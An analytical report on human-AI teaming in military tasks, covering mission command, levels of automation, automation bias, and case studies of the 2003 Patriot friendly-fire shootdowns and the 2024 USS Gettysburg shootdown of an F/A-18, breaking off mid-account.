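# Human-AI teaming in high-risk military tasks: missile defence, logistics and uncrewed underwater vehicles

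## What human-AI teaming and commander's intent mean

In human-AI teaming, one or more people and a software system share a task, and each depends on what the other does. Armed forces have worked this way in air defence since the 1980s. The American Patriot and Aegis systems, which date from that decade, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator activates the function, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting*. Newer software also drafts supply plans, recommends targets and steers uncrewed vehicles. Some of it works from a statement of what the commander wants and chooses the steps itself.

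*AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three questions to ask about software that advises commanders: whether its scope is clear, whether its training data supports its conclusions, and what the people and the machine can do as a single system. Before letting software act without asking first, a commander must also know what it will do when the situation no longer matches its instructions. Armies have long faced the same question with human subordinates, and they developed a way of commanding to deal with it.

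### Commander's intent and mission command

In mission command, leaders set intent and limits, and subordinates decide how to act within them. The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), gives three reasons for this: no plan covers every event, no single person knows enough to make every important decision, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more than headquarters. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army under Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted orders to name the objective and leave tactical detail to the officers carrying them out.

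The manual's best illustration is a letter of April 1864 from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman. Grant told Sherman to break up the opposing Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources inland, but left him "free to execute it in your own way". He also asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied by restating the aim in his own words and adding that the enemy must be kept too busy to send troops elsewhere, which Grant had not spelled out. Grant could therefore check that Sherman had understood him before the troops marched.

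Commander's intent is the short statement that makes this possible. The U.S. Army version gives the operation's purpose and desired end state, often with a few key tasks. Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), lists purpose, method and end state. Under the American manual, it should be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. The statement guides people when their orders don't cover a situation and sets the limits of their initiative.

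Here is an invented order to a lieutenant who leads a supply platoon:

> The **purpose** is for both gun batteries west of the river to keep firing through tomorrow's attack. The **method** is to move shells tonight by the north road in small groups of trucks. The **end state** is that by 0500 each battery holds 300 shells and every truck is back east of the river. The **limits** are that no truck uses the town bridge at any time and none crosses the river after first light.

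The lieutenant will infer a good deal that those four lines don't state. If a battery has moved three kilometres since the commander wrote them, she delivers to its new position. She loads shells that fit the guns, though the order gives only a number. If families are fleeing on foot along the north road, she does not drive through them, even though nobody told her not to. If the attack is called off, she stops, because the delivery no longer serves a purpose. If one battery still has no shells near dawn, she tries to reach her commander before she breaks a limit. A planning program given the same order as a quantity, a deadline and two prohibitions could satisfy all of them by delivering 300 shells of the wrong calibre on time to an empty field, leaving the guns unable to fire.

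Hepworth and colleagues, who argue for "meaningful human command" in place of continuous control, use an assessment that Bunker published in 2020 to examine whether the principles of mission command still apply when the subordinate is a machine. The answer is yes for competence but no for mutual trust, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine's behaviour but the machine cannot trust the commander. For shared understanding, intent, orders and disciplined initiative, the answer is "yes and no", since simple tasks translate well but broad ones carry implied actions that software may miss. The answer for risk acceptance is yes, because machines can quantify risk. That verdict seems generous, since calculating a one-in-ten chance of losing a truck is different from deciding that the delivery is worth it, and in the example the commander made that decision when setting the limits.

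Even among people, mission command limits subordinates' freedom. The U.S. Army tells commanders to vary control with the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, the unit's training and the level of trust and shared understanding. An air assault needs much tighter control than a pursuit because many units must move in step. Commanders also keep some decisions to themselves. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, warn that a commander who can see everything through sensors and AI analysis may start to closely supervise every tactical decision.

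### From manual control to full autonomy

Delegation means giving a person or machine authority to decide and act within stated limits. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided delegation to machines into ten levels, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory primer for air defenders. The levels fall roughly into four groups.

| Kind of control | Sheridan's levels | What the computer does |
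|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 1 | Gives no help |
| In-the-loop control | 2–5 | Offers a full set of actions, narrows it to a few, or suggests one; at level 5, carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| Supervisory (on-the-loop) control | 6–7 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in a set time; at level 7, acts and then always informs the operator |
| Full autonomy | 8–10 | Acts and informs the operator only if asked, or only if its own program calls for it; at level 10, ignores the operator |

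Under in-the-loop control, the machine cannot take the key action until a person authorises it. Under supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The boundary between supervisory control and full autonomy is blurry. At level 6, the operator can veto an action, but the veto is useful only if the seconds allowed are enough to decide. At level 7, the operator hears about a missile launch after it has happened and can at best prevent the next one.

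For this reason, the label is a poor guide to how much control a person has. A NATO working group, whose conclusions appear in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, listed five conditions for meaningful control. The person needs freedom to choose, a way to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. An operator who has four seconds to press an approve button is in the loop by definition but fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

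Different functions of the same system can also have different levels of autonomy. The National Academies committee, which wrote for the US military, asks two questions about autonomy: from whom, and to do what? An air-defence system might build tracks (its records of detected objects) with no human help, propose an identity for each track, and wait for an officer's permission to fire. It would be fully autonomous in building tracks but under in-the-loop control for firing. Sheridan uses "shared control" for cases where a person and a computer handle different parts of the job at the same time. Trading control means that one hands the job to the other, as when a Patriot crew switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode against a ballistic missile. Sharing control raises the problem of who does which tasks. The hard part of trading control is timing, especially knowing when to take it back.

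Two units can also run identical equipment at different levels of automation, because doctrine, training and certification shape how crews use it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* draws this point from comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. More automation changes the human's work without removing it. Hawley and colleagues describe operators who once handled a threat directly and now manage a pool of resources through the machine. They found that the problems of supervising are mostly losing track of the situation and losing the skills needed to take over.

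### Tool or teammate

The National Academies committee uses "team" to mean a group whose members depend on each other's work and together achieve more than the sum of their separate efforts. A rifle, a helmet and a map all improve an infantry soldier's performance, but they are not teammates. Several soldiers who report to the same officer but receive separate orders are not a team in this sense either.

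Researchers use the word much more loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers and found that the usual definitions do little to distinguish a teammate from a tool. Features of a team that recur in the literature include interdependence and lasting beyond a single interaction. The most common experiment paired one person with one AI in a game. The AI advised in 32 of the 54 studies in those papers and managed others in two. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one kind of team apply to another, and there is at least as much reason to doubt that they apply to a missile battery.

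Some researchers would avoid calling AI a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the term "supertools". The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this preference. Talk of teammates suggests shared goals and shared agency, which makes it unclear who answers for the result, while talk of tools keeps the person in charge. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Evans, Robbins and Bryson object on moral grounds. They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar standing, capable of comparable intentional action or moral responsibility, and that a human always chooses a machine's ends, even though the machine may have wide freedom over the means.

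The National Academies committee replies that armed forces have long worked with birds and mammals, and that calling something a team member does not make it equal in authority or responsibility. It also takes it as generally accepted that a human should be in charge. There is some evidence against the fear that responsibility will disappear. In the experiments of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible when the partner was an AI than when the partner was another person. This only partly eases Shneiderman's worry, because how people assign responsibility is a separate question from how to design a console that keeps it clear.

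Military doctrine strengthens the objection. Under U.S. Army rules, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a commander who delegates to software remains answerable, just as when delegating to a lieutenant. But the lieutenant is also accountable to the commander for how she used her authority. She can explain her decisions, and she has a career to lose. Software can't be held accountable in this way. "Team" can still describe how the work fits together, provided nobody takes it to imply that kind of accountability. Something else has to partly make up for the lack of it, and the main candidate is evidence gathered before the software is given authority.

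### Automation bias and assurance

That evidence has to cover the people as well as the machine. Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separate errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong prompt. In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

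In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, which discusses that study, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the bias weak when people never look at the contrary evidence available to them, and strong when they see it and follow the machine anyway. The distinction is useful because the remedies may differ. Someone who never looks might need a better display or more time, while someone who looks and defers has the wrong idea of what the machine can do. The paper does not count it as automation bias when an operator follows bad advice with no contrary evidence available or under an unreasonable workload.

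People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. They also cite earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies, so improving a machine can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

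Assurance is evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in the conditions in which it will be used. The evidence is test results, and the argument has to show that they apply to the actual place, enemy and crew. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the classic example of failure, an image classifier that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes and was then used in a desert. They add that tools to detect such failures automatically are generally lacking, and that a classifier can report high confidence in a wrong answer. A commander therefore cannot rely on being warned when the system fails.

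*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues for certification before the military awards a contract, because design choices largely determine what oversight is possible once a system is in the field. This is persuasive for displays and override controls, which a unit can hardly rebuild during a war, but it leaves out what changes later. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system, and that units renew their certification regularly. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) goes further, arguing that the military should judge how well the human and the machine fit together under uncertainty instead of relying on the model's reliability alone. The engine-fire study supports this, because testing only the checklist software would have shown how often it was wrong but not how many pilots would obey it.

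### Why missile defence, logistics and underwater work differ

Delegation is difficult in missile defence because there is so little time. Incoming weapons move so fast that Hawley and colleagues see no alternative to automated help, so commanders have to exercise much of their judgement before the attack, through the system's settings and rules. In logistics there is usually time to check, but errors in the data can be hard to see. Much of what a planning system needs is kept in individual units' own spreadsheets, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a plan that matches two aircraft, two pilots and four missiles without any record of whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile. The plan looks complete, so staff who believe that the software has already cross-checked everything may not ask. Radio carries poorly through seawater, so an uncrewed underwater vehicle may be out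 of contact when it meets something nobody foresaw. Hepworth and colleagues point out that control which depends on a continuous link is vulnerable to any enemy able to disrupt it. Under water, the sea alone can break the link. The vehicle must therefore have its purpose, limits and instructions for surprises on board at launch. Nobody can veto its actions until it makes contact again, even if the arrangement is officially described as supervisory control.

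## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. Both Patriot crews believed they were firing at a missile because their screens showed one. British and American investigators, a Pentagon advisory board and an Army psychologist examined the shootdowns. Much of their work remains classified, and the public accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown conflict.

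### From radar contact to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several launchers. The radar detects objects in the air, and a computer in the van tracks each one. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the interceptor flies towards a meeting point that the computer calculates before launch, receives corrections by radio on the way, and uses its own radar as it closes in. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and a tactical director there gives them orders.

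The computer also classifies each track, based on how the object's flight path and other characteristics compare with stored criteria and whether the object answers an IFF query. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A crew therefore had little reason to fire at a track marked as an aircraft, but if the computer marked the same aircraft as a missile, the crew might have only seconds to react.

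In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer assists, but nothing launches until the operator authorises it (in-the-loop control). In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator halts it (supervisory control). The operator can also abort a missile in flight. The launchers have a separate setting, which must be switched from standby to ready before they can fire.

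| | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if the operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless the operator stops it |

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace crowded with aircraft of both sides, where misidentification is far more likely. Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army emerged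 from the war confident in it. Hawley mainly criticises the mode's design for being close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement in progress.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their IFF query got no reply, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They killed both men aboard, whom MIT Technology Review's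 *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names as Kevin Main and David Williams. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) adds that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the launch.

The RAF board found that several safeguards had failed at once. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The board thought they should have covered only the types Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered that query either.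 The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. Planners had also drawn up the return route without considering where the Patriots were.

The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's actual weapons or on spotting false alarms. The RAF board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. How long they could have waited is unclear. The board put the time they had to decide at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at under ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments.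 The crew might have been able to call through the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasised the transponder's role in the Tornado shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that, according to the command, the Patriot crew followed procedure and was not negligent, and nobody was disciplined.

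Scharre treats the crew's decision as automation bias. That is doubtful under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, because the crew had no contrary evidence. Their display showed a hostile symbol, the aircraft did not answer the IFF query, and they had no outside information about the airspace. But they could have known that the symbol and the lack of a reply were poor guides. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, so an aircraft's failure to reply was weak evidence that it was hostile.

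Scharre also recounts a near miss about a day later. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot responded by firing on the radar and destroying it. No one was hurt.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley says they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The computer could keep tracking and classifying targets, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

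On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying south past Karbala after a bombing mission over Baghdad. One of the pilots was Lieutenant Nathan White. In his last e-mail home, UPI (2003) reported, White had listed avoiding American Patriots among his main worries. In Hawley's reconstruction, events on the ground went like this:

1. The batteries are in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, with their launchers on standby.
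2. The system reports an incoming ballistic missile. No such missile exists, and investigators later attribute the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wants the batteries prepared in case they have to engage, and orders: "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The launchers go from standby to ready.
5. Automatic mode requires no further instruction, so the first available launcher fires.
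6. Near the predicted meeting point the interceptor switches on its own seeker. It finds no ballistic missile, but White's aircraft is close by, and the interceptor hits it.

The order's effect depended on which mode the batteries were in. In semi-automatic mode, the launchers would have become ready to fire and waited for a decision, as the director wanted. In automatic mode, the standby setting was the only thing preventing a launch, so removing it was the same as ordering one. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

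A gun crew told to get ready will load and wait, because soldiers understand that somebody still has to decide to fire. Patriot's software had a launcher status and a mode, but no record of why the director wanted the status changed. Grant could have caught a misunderstanding in Sherman's reply before anyone moved, but here the first sign of one was a launch. The precaution taken after the Tornado shootdown also contributed to the misunderstanding. Commanders had used a launcher setting to add a human check to an automatic system, and the natural way to order the release of that setting sounded like an order to prepare.

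Other accounts differ on important points. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, writes that Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile heading for the area Patriot was defending. An American E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly, but Patriot held them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3's. Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), also describe a plane mistaken for a missile. One battery reported it to headquarters, which marked it as a missile track, and seconds later a second battery reported the same thing. Each report made everyone more confident, but the agreement was weaker evidence than they thought, because two batteries with the same criteria can make the same mistake about the same object.

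Scharre agrees with Hawley that the track was false, but he relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so their accounts are hardly independent. In 2007, however, Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the jet. Phantom tracks did occur in this war. The AI Incident Database reproduces a CBS report, based on a journalist's time with a Patriot battery, that describes spurious ballistic missiles on the operators' screens. The public evidence is not enough to determine which error happened on 2 April.

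The accounts also disagree about what the director did. Central Command says headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. CNA writes that the operator told the firing units to switch to "operate" mode and that the system engaged a few seconds later, which is very close to Hawley's version. Central Command may have described the order by its effect, which would reconcile the accounts. If so, its summary omits the most useful fact, that the person who gave the order may not have known it would cause a launch.

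### The dispute over blame

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer's reprimand for not stopping the engagement. The board believed there was enough evidence after the launch to justify aborting the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

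Hawley has the stronger argument about the seconds after launch. The director had to notice a launch that nobody had meant to order, work out that the target was wrong, and abort, while believing that a missile was on its way.

CNA makes the different criticism that the operator gave the order without examining the track and had not been monitoring the information available beforehand, including the aircraft's friendly identification. This criticism is harder to answer, and the behaviour it describes is closer to weak automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues use the term. It is uncertain how easily the operator could have found the contrary evidence. The Defense Science Board judged that the links needed to share and match tracks between Patriot, airborne radar and Navy ships were "simply not there", and that a battery could be very isolated.

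### Two in eleven

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which killed three people. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits Patriot with destroying all nine missiles, while the Defense Science Board lists eight successes and one probable success. The Board called the missile defence a substantial success because no ballistic missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths.

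Two of the 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the Army considered unacceptable. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, however. If each one carried the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 per cent to about 52 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the engagements were not independent. They shared software, training and crowded airspace, and commanders changed the launcher settings between the first shootdown and the second.

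Patriot could have fired at far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties (single flights by single aircraft) over 30 days, and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The board gives the ratio as 4,000 to 1. Suppose that the computer recognises all nine missiles and mistakes each friendly sortie for a missile with probability *f*. The expected number of false alarms is then 41,000 × *f*, and the share of alarms that are false is 41,000*f* ÷ (41,000*f* + 9).

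| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | Expected false alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

The third row reproduces the two shootdowns. By this count, Patriot did not engage 99.995 per cent of friendly sorties, yet almost one in five of its engagements was against a friendly aircraft. To reduce that share to one in a hundred, the error rate would have had to be about 1 in 450,000 friendly sorties.

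The model is crude because many sorties never came near a Patriot, while others passed several. With about 60 fire units deployed, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million error per observation could produce a shootdown. The third row also leaves out any misclassification that a crew caught in time. If the F/A-18 was shot down because of a phantom track, part of the problem was tracks that corresponded to no aircraft.

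The crews' trust was misplaced in this war but might have been reasonable in another, because the share of alarms that are false depends partly on how many missiles the enemy fires. At the error rate in the first row, 1 in 1,000, an operator who believes every alarm is wrong 82 per cent of the time when the enemy fires nine missiles. If the enemy fired 900, the same software would still produce 41 false alarms, but they would be 41 out of 941, or about 4 per cent. The Defense Science Board likewise said that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for Iraq. A test that measures only how often the classifier errs therefore cannot show how much operators should trust its alarms.

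### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory responded with the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the boards' reports, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. Vane wanted to know how air defence had reached a point where the two incidents were almost inevitable, rather than have the incidents themselves analysed again.

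Hawley first points to what he calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators. They gave little thought to what those tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how leaving them to people would affect the whole system's reliability.

This mattered more because the software was unreliable. A series of operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and operators' training and tactics did not account for it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the fault but never tested whether they could.

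Training made that less likely. Crews practised fixed drills, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and became good at routines without learning to question an odd track. After 1991 the Army had reduced its crews' experience level and training time, and it often put inexperienced soldiers in the key posts in the control van and at battalion headquarters. The apparent success against Scuds had also left a culture of trusting the system without question. Hawley argues that automation bias was to be expected by the time the war began.

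He has a stake in this account. He wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992 to warn about the use of automatic mode, but it had no effect. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But others reached similar conclusions. The RAF board criticised the same habits of fast reaction and trust. The Army's board of inquiry condemned rote drills and thought the crews' training was inadequate for such a lethal weapon. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control.

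The explanation accounts better for why errors of this kind were likely than for why these two occurred. The same software, drills and culture were present in the nine successful engagements. Hawley accepts this limit. He writes that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of error people will make with a machine, but not when or how often. His account also fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. A more expert crew on 23 March would have faced the same dead transponder and missing communications. Expertise might have taught them that an unanswered query meant little and that a few more seconds could change the classification, but it could not have given them the air picture.

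Scharre treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable over time in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. Scharre also credits the people involved with limiting the damage. They made mistakes in both engagements, but they could halt the system once something was plainly wrong. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft.

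### What changed afterwards

The first remedy came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

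The Vigilance project recommended redesigning the operators' role so that they exercise real control over engagements, and raising their expertise. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines the aim, "positive human control", as a firing decision based on conscious problem-solving rather than on going along with the machine. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to the encrypted IFF system, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of the air picture, and training with confusing scenarios and surprises. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft's IFF checked after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

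The Army did much of this. It added satellite radio at battalion headquarters, improved the classification software, and tested a larger command post to take over firing decisions from the two people in the van. It also gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes. With Weapon Safe on, the operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so crews no longer need to use the standby setting to keep the system from firing without their consent.

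Weapon Safe addresses the F/A-18 case because readying a launcher no longer means ordering it to fire. It would have done little for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did consent to the engagement. Under a later rule, in an Army manual cited by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. In 2003, Patriot classified the aircraft it shot down as these two types of missile. The rule therefore protects a friendly aircraft only if the computer has already recognised it as an aircraft.

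Training changed less. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software written partly to fix the faults exposed in Iraq. Hawley reports that the test unit was poorly prepared and that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. This is some of the best evidence for his argument, because the human failures recurred even though the software had changed. His team then worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration course in which expert instructors had soldiers practise hard cases repeatedly. The course went well, and units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. Routine postings kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. After a later test, the Pentagon's head of operational testing wrote that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

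By 2017 Hawley thought the most important improvement was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. Crews trained on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications. But training had not become much longer, and similar errors still appeared in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising one. He thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

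That weakens his own case for better training as the main remedy, because practice cannot fully make up for people being bad at the task. He still wanted to keep automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm crews who insist on approving every shot. He asked that crews learn from experience when to trust the system, that the Army give them the time and hard cases they need to become expert, and that developers test designs with skilled operators early enough to change them.

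## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook them for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. One interceptor destroyed the first jet just after its two crew members ejected, and another narrowly missed the second. The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets only as "unknown" contacts, and the crew decided that they were missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, had seen a missile symbol on their screens.

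The ship had a recently upgraded version of Aegis, one of the most modern in service. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described the shootdown as even more puzzling for that reason. In December 2025, the Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation that explains much of the puzzle.

### The night of 21 December

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Truman's strike group, which had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier. That evening the group launched its first strike on Yemen. The chronology below combines *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis of the redacted report by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, with an Air Force Times account.

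| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49–17:11 | Fighters launch to defend the ships, followed by an E-2D radar aircraft |
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share positions; two minutes later the strike aircraft launch |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons and turn back; the E-2D tracks eight more threats, and commanders reassign some of the returning jets to air defence |
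| About 21:10 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile; Link 16 returns at about this time |
| 21:51 | All the strike aircraft are back on the carrier; some defensive fighters, the refuelling jets and the E-2D are still flying |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24–23:25 | The ship announces that it is engaging and fires the first missile in self-defence |
| 23:25–23:26 | A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us"; the ship fires at the second jet |
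| Until about 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

The first jet was a tanker that had just refuelled the second. It had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. Its crew watched the launch and assumed the ship was firing at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind, about a minute away at that speed. Its pilot accelerated and had a hand on the ejection handle when the missile's motor burned out.

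According to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, because somebody on board shouted "abort". WHRO reports 92 seconds between the two launches, whereas Shukla reports about 40. The longer gap would make it harder to excuse those who could have stopped the second shot.

### What the equipment got wrong

A warship can normally recognise a friendly aircraft by sending an encrypted IFF query, by receiving the position and identity that the aircraft broadcasts over Link 16, or by using the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that pools radar data from ships and aircraft. The Gettysburg had known problems with all three when it deployed.

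IFF had the worst problems. Watchstanders, the sailors at the consoles, told investigators that the display sometimes showed old replies, failed to show encrypted ones, or did not match replies with the tracks from CEC. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Navy officer as saying that the fault in the link between IFF and the rest of the system affected ships "across the board". Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and even when it was running, the ship had trouble with the position reports that friendly aircraft send over it.

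The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The E-2D overhead had radar trouble too. The crew therefore probably had little history for the two tracks. A jet that operators have followed from its refuelling area is much easier to recognise than one that first appears close to the ship, heading towards it.

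So the equipment failed to identify two friendly jets as friendly. This was a serious error, but a smaller one than Patriot's in 2003. No public account indicates that Aegis classified the jets as missiles or recommended firing at them.

### Faults that the new watch did not know about

In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven encrypted IFF failures a day. Five more failures and resets occurred in the last five hours. Shukla notes that the ship did not report these up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required every American unit to have working IFF. The group's staff therefore did not know that their air-defence ship had trouble identifying friendly forces.

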